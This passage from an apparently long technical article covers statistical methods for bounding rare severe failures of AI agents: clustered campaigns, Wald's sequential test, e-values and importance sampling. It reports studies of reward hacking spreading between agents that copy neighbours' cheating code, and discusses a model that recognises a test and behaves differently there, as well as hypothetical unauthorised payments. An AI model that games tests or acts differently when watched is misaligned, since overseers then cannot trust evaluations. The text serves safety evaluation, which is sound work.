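| 1 | 211 | 211 | 211 |
| 5 | 183 | 915 | 508 |
| 10 | 157 | 1,570 | 561 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 441 |
| 100 | 44 | 4,400 | 212 |

Ten repeats per template do better than 30, with about half as many campaigns, and anything from 5 to 20 is nearly as good. But even the best plan only lowers the bound to 0.5%. Reaching 0.1% with ten repeats per template would take about 840 templates and more than five times the budget.

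The best number of repeats falls from about 50 at a correlation of 0.01 to two or three at 0.8. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* gives plans for accepting or rejecting a batch based on a small sample. In one example with a correlation of 0.01, two clusters of 13 checks cost $1,260, while 20 clusters of one check cost $10,200. Both plans keep the chance of wrongly accepting a batch and the chance of wrongly rejecting one below 10%.

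When correlation is higher, adding repeats may not be enough to reach the target precision. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* considers a medical trial with 14 groups of participants and a target margin of error of 10%. At a correlation of 0.10, 51 participants per group are enough. At 0.15, no group size is enough, but a trial with 20 groups would need only 28 participants in each.

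### Agents that influence each other

When agents share an environment, one agent's failure can cause another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this with programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests, so an agent that wrote such code to pass the faulty test had cheated.

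Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6-luna. In each round, an agent could see the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

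Neighbours also share the same problem and point in the experiment, so influence may not explain all of the gap between 44% and 2%. Vaid's controlled experiments give stronger evidence. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Testers therefore have to measure the strength of this dependence for each model.

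On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, counting each agent once per round. If these were independent trials, the upper bound on the cheating rate would be 0.1%, but they all came from one problem and, judging by the size of the networks, only about four networks. A tester who used only that problem would have seen no sign of the 30% rate on the other.

Vaid also measured how cheating carries over from one task to the next. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent continued from the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect was much smaller through notes than within a conversation, which is mildly encouraging for agents whose context is cleared between sessions.

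When agents share an environment, the safest unit to count is the whole environment. If the developer runs 60 simulated offices with 50 agents in each, and none of the 3,000 campaigns fails, counting offices gives an upper bound of about 4.9% on the failure rate per office. Giving every agent its own office would make the campaigns independent, but the test would miss failures that spread between agents in real use.

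When several agents fail in the same way, it can be hard to tell whether the failure spread between them or they share a tendency toward it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used exploits others had suggested on a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed, because the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

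### A fault in every copy

Using the same model in all 2,995 office campaigns doesn't by itself invalidate the bound. A fault that leads to severe actions in 1 campaign in 1,000 is part of the rate the developer wants to estimate. The bound fails if the fault depends on something that stays constant throughout the test but varies in real use, such as the date or the version of the mail software. The whole test is then a single cluster, and new templates don't help if they keep that condition the same.

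Kaur considers a model that recognises a test and adopts a single policy for the whole of it. The results then depend on the model's safety only through that policy, so there is a limit to what the trials can reveal, however many are run. If the office agent can tell from an obvious flaw in the simulated mail server that it is being tested, 2,995 clean campaigns may show only how it behaves when it knows it is in a test.

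A shared fault can also cause failures in use to cluster in time. If a widely circulated document triggers the fault in many agents at once, the earlier average of five failures a month among 5,000 office agents could come from 500 failures in one month out of 100 and none in the other 99.

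## Checking results as they arrive and stopping early

Campaigns finish one after another, so the developer will see most of the results before the last campaign ends. If a failure turns up among the first 1,000 campaigns, the zero-failure plan can no longer succeed and there is no reason to run the other 1,995. After 2,000 campaigns without a failure, the developer will probably ask whether that is enough evidence to stop. A *sequential test* fixes in advance how each result counts towards a verdict, so the tester can check the results at any time and stop when the evidence is strong enough.

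### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

The zero-failure test has a 5% chance of passing an agent that fails in exactly 1 campaign in 1,000. Checking the results after every campaign doesn't change that chance, because the agent can't pass before campaign 2,995 and any failure ends the test. The chance rises if the developer runs more campaigns after a failure, as in the earlier example of a test extended to 4,742. It keeps rising if the developer recalculates the Clopper–Pearson bound after every campaign and passes the agent the first time the bound drops below 0.001, because each further failure delays the next chance to pass but doesn't end the test.

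| Developer gives up after | Failures tolerated by then | Chance that an agent at 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 campaigns | 0 | 5.0% |
| 4,742 campaigns | 1 | 7.6% |
| 6,294 campaigns | 2 | 9.4% |
| 7,752 campaigns | 3 | 10.8% |

A developer who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually pass the agent, because random variation in the observed failure rate is certain to bring the bound below the limit. The effect is larger for ordinary comparisons, where every look at the data adds another chance of a false result. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of two groups that did not differ. When they checked each study up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, 37.6% of the studies produced a false positive.

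Clinical trials handle this by planning a few looks and dividing the 5% among them. The developer could pass the agent if it has no failures after 3,688 campaigns or exactly one after 4,992, with each look using half of the 5%. An agent that fails in 1 campaign in 10,000 has about an 8% chance of being rejected, the same as in the fixed test that allows one failure in 4,742. But the two-look plan needs only about 3,900 campaigns on average for such an agent, because it usually ends at the first look.

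### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. It allows a look after every item. The tester names two failure rates, an acceptable rate a and an unacceptable rate u, and keeps a running score of how much better u explains the results than a does. After n campaigns with k failures the score is

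L = k × ln(u/a) − (n − k) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − u)]

The tester also chooses α, the chance of rejecting an agent that fails at the acceptable rate, and β, the chance of accepting one that fails at the unacceptable rate. The tester accepts the agent when L falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], rejects it when L rises to ln[(1 − β)/α], and otherwise runs another campaign.

For the office agent, let a be 1 in 10,000, u be 1 in 1,000 and both error rates be 5%. The score starts at zero and the limits are −2.944 and +2.944. Each clean campaign lowers the score by 0.0009005, so with no failures the agent needs 3,270 campaigns to be judged acceptable. Each failure raises the score by ln 10, or 2.303, which takes about 2,560 more clean campaigns to offset.

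| Failures so far | Reject if they all came within | Accept after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,270 campaigns |
| 1 | – | 5,828 campaigns |
| 2 | 1,846 campaigns | 8,386 campaigns |
| 3 | 4,404 campaigns | 10,944 campaigns |

One failure is never enough to reject the agent, however early it occurs. This fits the earlier finding that a single failure is weak evidence against an agent.

Wald's approximation for the expected number of campaigns divides the average final score by the average change in score per campaign:

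E(N) ≈ {P(accept) × ln[β/(1 − α)] + P(reject) × ln[(1 − β)/α]} / {p × ln(u/a) − (1 − p) × ln[(1 − a)/(1 − u)]}

Here p is the agent's true failure rate. The formula gives about 3,950 campaigns when p is 1 in 10,000 and 1,890 when p is 1 in 1,000. Both figures are too low because the formula assumes that the score stops exactly at a limit. When failures are rare, one failure moves the score so far that it usually jumps well past the rejection limit. An exact calculation gives about 4,160 and 2,480 campaigns.

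The same jumps shift the error rates. The actual chance of rejecting the good agent is about 2.4%, and the chance of accepting the bad one is about 5.1%, slightly above the developer's 5% target. Moving the acceptance limit to ln 0.05 keeps the chance of accepting the bad agent below 5% but raises the number of clean campaigns required to 3,327.

A fixed-size test that keeps both errors below 5% needs 6,294 campaigns and passes the agent if there are at most two failures. Wald's test needs about a third fewer campaigns on average when the agent is good. The reduction is smaller when the agent is bad, because the fixed-size test can also stop early, at the third failure. If the agent's failure rate lies between the two rates, at about 1 in 2,560, Wald's test averages 5,300 campaigns, and about a quarter of such tests run past 6,294. The developer therefore needs to set a maximum length. Treating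 a test that is still undecided at that point as not passed keeps the chance of a false pass within its limit.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's sequential test to check whether an agent has got worse after a change. The worked example compares failure rates of 10% and 20%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a decline. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 109 trials. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 trials for an unchanged agent and 34 for a worse one, but the formula in the paper gives about 54 in both cases.

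In the experiment, agents running on four models did shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, and the sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100. But every agent passed every trial, so there was no decline in the pass rate to detect. The experiment measured how quickly the test accepts a flawless agent when it has to make only a coarse distinction. Passing all 22 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 13%. Bhardwaj also notes that the evaluation did not cover agents that work for hundreds of steps.

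### Betting against a high failure rate

Wald's test needs a stopping rule, but *e-values* don't. An e-value is easiest to understand as the money held by a bettor who starts with 1 unit and bets that each campaign will be clean, at odds that are fair if the agent fails in exactly 1 campaign in 1,000. Each unit staked returns 1/0.999 units after a clean campaign and nothing after a failure. If the agent's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the bettor can't expect to profit, and the chance of *ever* holding 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 as soon as the bettor's money reaches 20 units.

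The 1-in-20 limit, known as Ville's inequality, applies to the whole game, so it holds however often the developer looks at the results and whatever their reason for stopping. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value method gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

A bettor who stakes everything on every campaign has (1/0.999)^n units after n clean campaigns. This passes 20 at n = 2,995, the same number that the fixed-size test requires. Checking after every campaign therefore requires no extra campaigns here, but a single failure leaves the bettor with nothing left to bet. To tolerate failures, the bettor has to hold some money in reserve, so the winnings grow more slowly.

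| Share of money staked on each campaign | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | never passes | never passes |
| 90% | 3,327 | 5,885 | 8,443 |
| 50% | 5,987 | 7,374 | 8,760 |
| Fixed-size test planned for that number of failures | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The 90% bet is Wald's test in another form. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that Wald's test without its acceptance limit is a test by e-values. In that paper, accepting means keeping the assumption the bettor is trying to disprove, which here is that the agent is unsafe. The developer can also split the starting money between strategies. With half on each of the 100% and 90% bets, the agent passes after 3,139 clean campaigns, or after 6,655 if one fails.

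Brannath and Fischer also point out that a tester can report an e-value that falls short of the threshold and continue the test later. If the money runs out after 2,000 clean campaigns, the all-in bettor holds 7.4 units. Another 995 clean campaigns next quarter would complete the proof, provided the agent hasn't changed. The fixed-size test has no rule for extending a test that ended early.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, simulated 8,000 series of 500 runs by an agent whose success rate was exactly at the 80% limit. Across six stakes, the agent wrongly passed in at most 4.71% of the series. They also report that a poorly chosen stake made certification 28 times slower. But that comparison uses the times of agents that passed by luck, so it doesn't show how long a good agent would take. The failure rate in the simulation was 20%, which is 200 times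 the office target.

The method doesn't require runs to be independent, but it does assume that if the agent is unsafe, the next campaign has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, whatever happened in earlier ones. Campaigns built from shared templates can violate this assumption. Suppose each office template either always fails or never fails, and 1 in 1,000 possible templates always fails. A set of 100 templates has a 90% chance of containing no bad one, and 30 clean repeats of each would then take the all-in bettor past 20. Placing one bet per template avoids the problem.

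A *confidence sequence* turns the bets into a running bound. The tester imagines a separate bettor for every possible failure rate and rules out each rate whose bettor's money has reached 20. As *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025) explains, testing a value is the same as checking whether it has left the confidence sequence. This bound has a 95% chance of never being wrong, whereas an ordinary bound has a 95% chance of being right at one planned time. With all-in bets, it equals the ordinary bound at every step until the first failure. If that failure comes in campaign 1,000, the bound stays at 0.3% permanently.

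For rare events, the choice of confidence sequence greatly affects the upper limit. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one whose margin depends only on the number of runs. Its upper limit is about 3.2% after 2,995 clean runs, and reaching 0.1% would take about 3.4 million. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) shows that sequences built from bets are tighter because they adapt to data with little variation. A long series of clean campaigns has almost no variation.

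A different kind of rule stops testing when an estimate looks precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once a Bayesian interval for the score is narrow enough. The tool saved between 57% and 97% of about 2,000 planned trials in nine settings, and the average score changed by only 0.006. The lowest success rate in those settings was about 5%, and the interval could be up to 5 percentage points wide, which is 50 times the office agent's target.

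Pilditch warns that early stopping can miss rare events. For rates below 1%, the tool therefore multiplies the measured width by five before comparing it with the threshold. With the same threshold, it could still stop when the interval was 1 point wide, ten times the target. To reach the target, the developer would have to set a far smaller threshold, which would remove most of the saving from stopping early.

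### Campaigns that have not finished

All these methods assume that the tester knows the outcome of each campaign included in the calculation. At an early look, many campaigns are still running, and one that has reached session 10 without a failure may fail in session 20. If all the campaigns start together, an early look misses late failures just as a test of short campaigns does.

Staggered starts reduce the error but don't remove it. Suppose each campaign has 20 one-hour sessions and the developer starts 100 campaigns every hour. After 30 hours, 3,000 campaigns have started but only 1,100 have finished. If none has failed, counting all 3,000 as clean gives an upper bound on the failure rate of just under 0.1%, while counting only the finished ones gives 0.27%. An agent that fails in 1 campaign in 1,000, always in session 20, has a 33% chance of showing no failures at this check.

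The simplest remedy is to enter each result only when its campaign reaches the horizon, in the order the campaigns started. The developer then has to wait until hour 49 for 3,000 results. Entering each failure as soon as it occurs also keeps the claim valid, because it can only make passing harder. But Wald's test would then reject good agents too often, because failures would be entered early while clean results would still be entered only at the horizon.

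The developer can use the unfinished campaigns by betting on sessions, but only with a model of the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the agent at the limit fails in about 1 session in 20,000, and each clean session counts the same. The 41,000 sessions in the 30 hours would then lower the bound to 0.15%, and a developer who keeps starting campaigns could make the claim at hour 40. If failures cluster at month end, the extra 19,000 sessions from unfinished campaigns provide no information about them, and the bound is wrong. This is the censoring problem again, except that the developer now chooses when to look.

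The test plan also needs a rule for crashed runs. In one part of their study, Bhardwaj and colleagues lost 1,365 of 2,000 runs, nearly all because a model returned empty text. They treat the remaining results as a selected sample, since a model that returns nothing would probably have failed the task. Their software records such runs as "unevaluated" so they don't count as compliant. Dropping crashed runs from a claim about rare failures is risky for the same reason. Unless the developer can show that the crashes were unrelated to the agent's behaviour, the cautious choice is to count them as failures.

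Another way to save time is to predict how an unfinished run will end. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops benchmark runs early and estimates the result from the partial run, using reference answers and records of other agents. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also limits how often it stops a run that would have succeeded. It uses a verifier, a model that scores each action an agent takes. From past runs with known outcomes, the method learns how many times more likely a series of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. It stops a run when this ratio crosses a threshold, which is set to keep mistaken stops rare.

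Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On one of the mathematics sets, the agent got 57% of the answers right without early stopping. With early stopping, it got 49% right and used 84% as many tokens. On a question-answering set, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the method stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones.

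The saving comes from stopping runs that are going to fail, which made up 43% of the mathematics set. In the office test they would be 1 in 1,000 or fewer, so stopping them would save almost nothing. The developer would instead want to stop campaigns that are going to end without a failure. Sadhuka and colleagues mention that a user can swap the roles of successful and failed runs and limit the share of failures missed. With their settings, limiting that share to 5% takes at least 116 failed runs for calibration. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting those would take about 116,000 campaigns, nearly 40 times as many as the test itself. Sadhuka and colleagues leave the detection of unsafe runs to future work.

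### Fixing the agent and testing again

A developer whose agent fails the test will usually look for the cause, change something and test the new version. Suppose the agent fails in 1 campaign in 1,000 and none of the changes has any effect. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Ending each test at its first failure also shortens the tests, to 950 campaigns on average, so the developer would get a passing version after about 19,000 campaigns on average without having fixed anything.

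The problem is worst for agents close to the limit. An agent that fails in 1 campaign in 500 has only a 0.25% chance of passing each time, or about 2.5% over ten tries. But a developer who has already removed the obvious faults is likely to have an agent close to the limit.

Dividing the permitted error across versions keeps the overall chance of a false pass at 5%. If the developer plans for up to ten versions, each gets 0.5% and must complete 5,296 campaigns without a failure. If the number of versions isn't fixed, the developer can give 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, and half the previous version's share to each one after that. The first version then needs 3,688 campaigns without a failure, the second 4,380 and the tenth 9,923. Each new version needs about 693 more campaigns than the last, so this schedule suits a developer who expects to need only a few versions.

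The developer could also carry the old record forward. If version 1 fails in campaign 2,000, a bettor using the 90% stake holds about 0.6 units at that point and needs 3,885 clean campaigns from version 2 to reach 20. Carrying the record forward protects against fixes that do nothing. But reaching 20 shows only that at least one of the versions was below the limit, and it may have been version 1. To claim that version 2 is below the limit, the developer has to assume that the change did not make the agent worse.

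Bhardwaj proposes a similar shortcut in *AgentAssay*, a "warm start" that begins a new version's test with evidence carried over from the old version's results. It keeps its error rate only if the pass rate has changed by at most half the difference the test is meant to detect. That assumption is hard to justify after a fix, which is meant to change the failure rate. It is even harder to justify for a new model or memory system, and a fresh test with a share of the 5% is safer.

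Dividing the error rate works only if each version is tested on newly drawn campaigns. Suppose the failure came from an imported note about expense recipients, and the developer adds a rule against that kind of note. Rerunning the same 2,995 scenarios will probably produce no failures, because the developer has removed the only one they were known to contain. The agent may be no better at handling notes that the test never included. The old scenarios are still useful for confirming that the repair works, but the claim has to be based on campaigns that played no part in designing the repair.

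## Sampling dangerous conditions more often and correcting for it

The tests described so far sample campaigns in the proportions expected in use, so most of the 2,995 office campaigns would contain nothing likely to cause a severe action. A developer who knows which conditions are dangerous can make them more common in the test and correct for this when calculating the result.

### Forcing a known trigger

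Suppose one office campaign in 1,000 includes an email asking the agent to change a supplier's bank details. A test of 2,995 ordinary campaigns would contain about three such emails. With *stratified sampling*, the developer divides campaigns into groups called strata, tests each group separately, and combines the results according to how common each group is in use. If s is the share of campaigns with the email, the campaign failure probability is

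P = s × P(failure with the email) + (1 − s) × P(failure without it)

Suppose the developer plants the email in 300 campaigns and none of them fails. By the rule of three, the failure rate with the email is at most about 1%. Since s is 0.001, campaigns with the email add at most about 1 in 100,000 to the campaign failure probability. An ordinary test would need about 300,000 campaigns to bound that contribution as tightly, because it would take that many to include 300 with the email.

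Forcing the email also exposes faults that an ordinary test would probably miss. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment in 10% of the campaigns that include the email, it fails in 1 campaign in 10,000 overall and has a 74% chance of passing the ordinary test. The 300 campaigns with the forced email would produce about 30 failures.

The campaigns without the email still need their own bound. If the developer bounds the two groups separately and adds the results, they have to split the 5% chance of error between the two bounds. With 2.5% for each, the 300 clean campaigns limit the failure rate with the email to 1.2%, and the developer needs 3,729 clean campaigns without it to bring the total below 1 in 1,000. Because the email group adds little to the total, allocating 0.1% to that group and 4.9% to the other reduces the number of clean campaigns needed without the email to 3,082.

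A plan that allows no failures in either group can avoid the split. Of the agents that miss the target, the one most likely to pass fails only in campaigns without the email. Running 2,992 of those campaigns gives a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Adding the 300 forced campaigns brings the total to 3,292, about 10% more than the ordinary test. The developer learns far more about the email this way, but doesn't need any fewer campaigns to support the overall claim.

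The claim does take fewer campaigns to support if failures are impossible outside one group. Suppose the software blocks every kind of severe action unless an employee has switched on extra permissions, which happens in one campaign in 50. The failure rate with those permissions only has to be below 5%, and 59 clean campaigns are enough to show that. This relies on the block working every time. The developer would have to show that from the software's design, since showing it by running campaigns would take as many campaigns as the original test.

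The developer also has to know how common the trigger is. If the email really appears in 1 campaign in 100, its possible contribution is ten times larger. Estimating its frequency from records adds uncertainty. If 10 of 10,000 logged campaigns contained the email, and the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error each for its frequency and the failure rate, the bound on its contribution rises from 1 to about 2.2 in 100,000.

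The forced campaigns must also resemble the real ones that contain the trigger. If suppliers mostly send such emails at month end, when the agent has weeks of notes, planting the email in session 1 tests an easier case. Using the same wording 300 times has the same problem as repeating a template.

### Weighting each failure

Strata become unwieldy when there are many conditions, since ten yes-or-no conditions already make 1,024 groups. *Importance sampling* deals with them all at once. The developer draws campaigns from an altered distribution and gives each one an importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of campaign x in use and q(x) is its probability in the test. With F equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n campaigns is

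estimate = [w(1) × F(1) + w(2) × F(2) + … + w(n) × F(n)] / n

This estimate is unbiased because the expected value of one term is the sum over all possible campaigns of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x). The q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of p(x) × F(x), which is the campaign failure probability. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every campaign that could occur in use and fail. If the test distribution leaves some of them out, the estimate misses their share of the risk no matter how many campaigns the developer runs.

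Suppose the developer raises the frequency of the bank-details email from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 and changes nothing else. All the other probabilities, including those of the agent's words, cancel out of the ratio, so the developer doesn't need to know them. A campaign with the email has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and one without it has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If 50 of 1,000 campaigns fail, all of them with the email, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

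The variance of the estimate is

variance = [average of w² × F in the test − P²] / n

In this example the standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 campaigns for the same precision. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

variance = (P²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the failure rate in the test, and D is the variance of the failing campaigns' weights divided by the square of their mean. Making failures more common reduces the (1 − r)/r term. But if the test makes some kinds of failure much more common than others, their weights differ widely and D grows.

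If the agent also fails in 1 in 100,000 of the campaigns without the email, the true failure rate rises by only a tenth, but the standard error jumps from 14% to about 130% of the rate, because each of those failures has a weight of about 2 instead of 0.002. A single such failure would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000. But the test has a 99.5% chance of containing none, in which case both the estimate and the standard error calculated from the data look fine.

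A common check on the weights is the *effective sample size*, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of campaigns if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single campaign dominates. It is about 500 for the 1,000 campaigns above, and 50 for the 50 failing campaigns, since they all have the same weight. Neither figure would change if the agent had a second way of failing that the test didn't bring out. Yang and colleagues, whose method uses effective sample size during training, also warn that it covers only the weights of outputs that were actually drawn.

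The estimate can also be zero even when the event is possible. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often random inputs make a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, choose a particular next token. For the rarest tokens, with probabilities down to 1 in 1 billion, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, so it returned zero. Every target token had a probability above zero, so these estimates were zero because the search had failed.

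### What length does to the weights

If the test alters something in every session, the campaign's weight is the product of 20 session weights. For example, the office agent might have a 10% chance of receiving a misleading email on any working day, which the developer raises in the test. The weights always average 1, so their spread depends only on their *second moment*, the average of the squared weight. If the sessions are independent, the campaign's second moment is the product of the sessions' second moments, and the effective sample size is approximately the number of campaigns divided by that product.

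| Daily chance of the email in the test | Second moment for one session | Second moment for 20 sessions | Effective size of 2,995 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2,455 |
| 23.4% | 1.1 | 6.7 | 445 |
| 45.2% | 1.5 | about 3,300 | 0.9 |
| 59.2% | 2 | about 1 million | 0.003 |

If the weights have a second moment of 1.5 per session, the whole test gives less information than one ordinary campaign. To avoid this, the developer can toss a coin before each campaign, planting a misleading email in one randomly chosen session on heads and drawing the campaign as in ordinary use on tails. Every campaign that could occur in use then has at least half its usual probability in the test, so no weight can exceed 2, however many sessions the campaign has.

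Altering the agent's own words is much riskier. If the agent writes 5,000 tokens per session, a campaign has 100,000 tokens, and even a second moment of 1.0001 per token would multiply to about 22,000 over the campaign. The estimate's variance depends only on the campaigns that fail, so a test distribution that changed exactly the right tokens could avoid this growth, but it would be hard to find. For long campaigns, it is safer to alter a few features of the environment and leave every token to the agent, which also works with hosted models.

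### When no altered campaign fails

Without outside knowledge of where failures occur, no choice of test distribution can bring the zero-failure bound below 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in a test filled with misleading emails therefore can't claim a lower rate from the data alone. An agent that fails equally often under all conditions has the same failure rate in that test as in an ordinary one, so the altered test wouldn't detect it any sooner.

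The bound is usually worse, because making some conditions more common makes others rarer. If no weight exceeds W, the failure rate in use is at most W times the rate in the test, so the bound is W × 3/n. With the coin toss, W is 2, so the office developer would need 5,990 clean campaigns instead of 2,995. If the weights have no upper limit, a clean record gives no bound.

When some campaigns do fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply either, since it counts failures and these have different weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound for this case. The campaigns must be independent, the tester must be able to calculate each one's probability under both distributions, and the weights must have a known maximum. To get that maximum, they use a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share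 α of the runs from the altered distribution and the rest from the ordinary one, so that W = 1/(1 − α). The coin toss is a defensive mixture with α = 0.5. With a permitted error of 5%, the bound is

estimate + √(2 × V × 3.69/n) + 7 × 3.69 × W/[3 × (n − 1)]

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and 3.69 is ln(2/0.05).

The last term allows for failures that the test may have missed, and it is the largest term when failures are rare. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 campaigns, half of them with the bank-details email, and 500 of those with the email fail. The estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the square-root term adds only about 1 in 100,000, but the last term adds 17 in 10,000. This gives a bound of 0.18%, which is above the target. An ordinary test of 10,000 campaigns with one failure would have met the target, with a bound of 0.05%. If no campaigns fail, the formula requires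 about 17,200 campaigns to reach 0.1%, nearly three times as many as the simpler formula, W × 3/n.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated car with cruise control and on a simulated quadrotor drone. The drone's true failure rate was about 1.37%, and a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. This gain is small, and it was measured at a failure rate 14 times the office target. Importance sampling is better suited to estimating how much known dangers contribute to the failure rate than to ruling out unknown ones.

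### Finding the conditions to alter

The best test distribution depends on how likely failure is under each condition, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), using a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. They changed only the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track, not the agent's behaviour. They proved that in this case the most precise estimate comes from drawing each condition in proportion to its usual frequency times the square root of its failure rate. Suppose the office agent fails in 10% of campaigns with the bank-details email and in 1 in 10,000 without it. Failure is then 1,000 times as likely with the email, but the best test raises the odds of the email only about 32-fold, so it appears in about 3% of campaigns, far fewer than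 half.

The humanoid fell in about 1 in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to show which conditions were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. Finding a single failure took 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took only 14 times fewer for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid, because an estimate has to account for every way of failing rather than find just one.

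The method depends on the final agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors. In case it doesn't, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The developer of an office agent could likewise learn from an older model's failures or from minor errors. But severe failures may have different causes from minor ones, in which case the test would concentrate on the wrong campaigns.

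Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied the idea to language models with arithmetic word problems. They used nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each of which could generate about 100,000 problems. To filter out random slips, they counted a failure only when the majority vote over several answers was wrong. The remaining failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

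Their procedure, the *cross-entropy method*, starts by drawing every value equally often. After each round, it shifts the probabilities towards the values that appeared in failures, using importance weights to correct for the earlier shifts. The final distribution includes some ordinary sampling to limit how large the weights can get. For equally tight confidence intervals, the method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling. The 156-fold reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where one value accounted for 81% of the failures. On another template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 3.7 times fewer runs with a vote over four answers and 16 times fewer with a vote over 16, because larger votes left a more regular pattern of failures.

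These savings apply only to problems that failed fairly often, because Kim and colleagues left out pairs of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate. A round without failures also leaves their distribution unchanged. At the office target of 1 in 1,000, collecting even ten severe failures would take about 10,000 campaigns, more than three times the size of the ordinary test. The design would otherwise suit the office agent well, because a scenario template also has blanks to fill, such as the sender of a note or the day it arrives.

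### Altering the model's own outputs

Three other experiments from 2026 keep the prompt fixed and change how the model answers it. They estimate much lower probabilities, but with short outputs. The ALE method, which Reichherzer and colleagues used to compare two code-writing models, also reweights samples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, the largest of them Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. To make harmful answers more common, the researchers created an unsafe version of each model by *activation steering*, which adds a harmful direction to the model's internal activations as it generates text. They found this direction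 much as Nazeri and colleagues found theirs.

Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may hardly ever write those answers. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, with the option of switching to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

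The comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't measure the method's accuracy in the rarest cases. Blending also protects less against large weights here than in Dietrich and colleagues' bound, because it happens at each token. If half the probability at every token comes from the original model, a weight can reach 2 for one token and 2^100 for a hundred tokens.

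Angell and colleagues also found that the probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request doesn't reliably predict the probability for another. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for a single office prompt could be just as unrepresentative.

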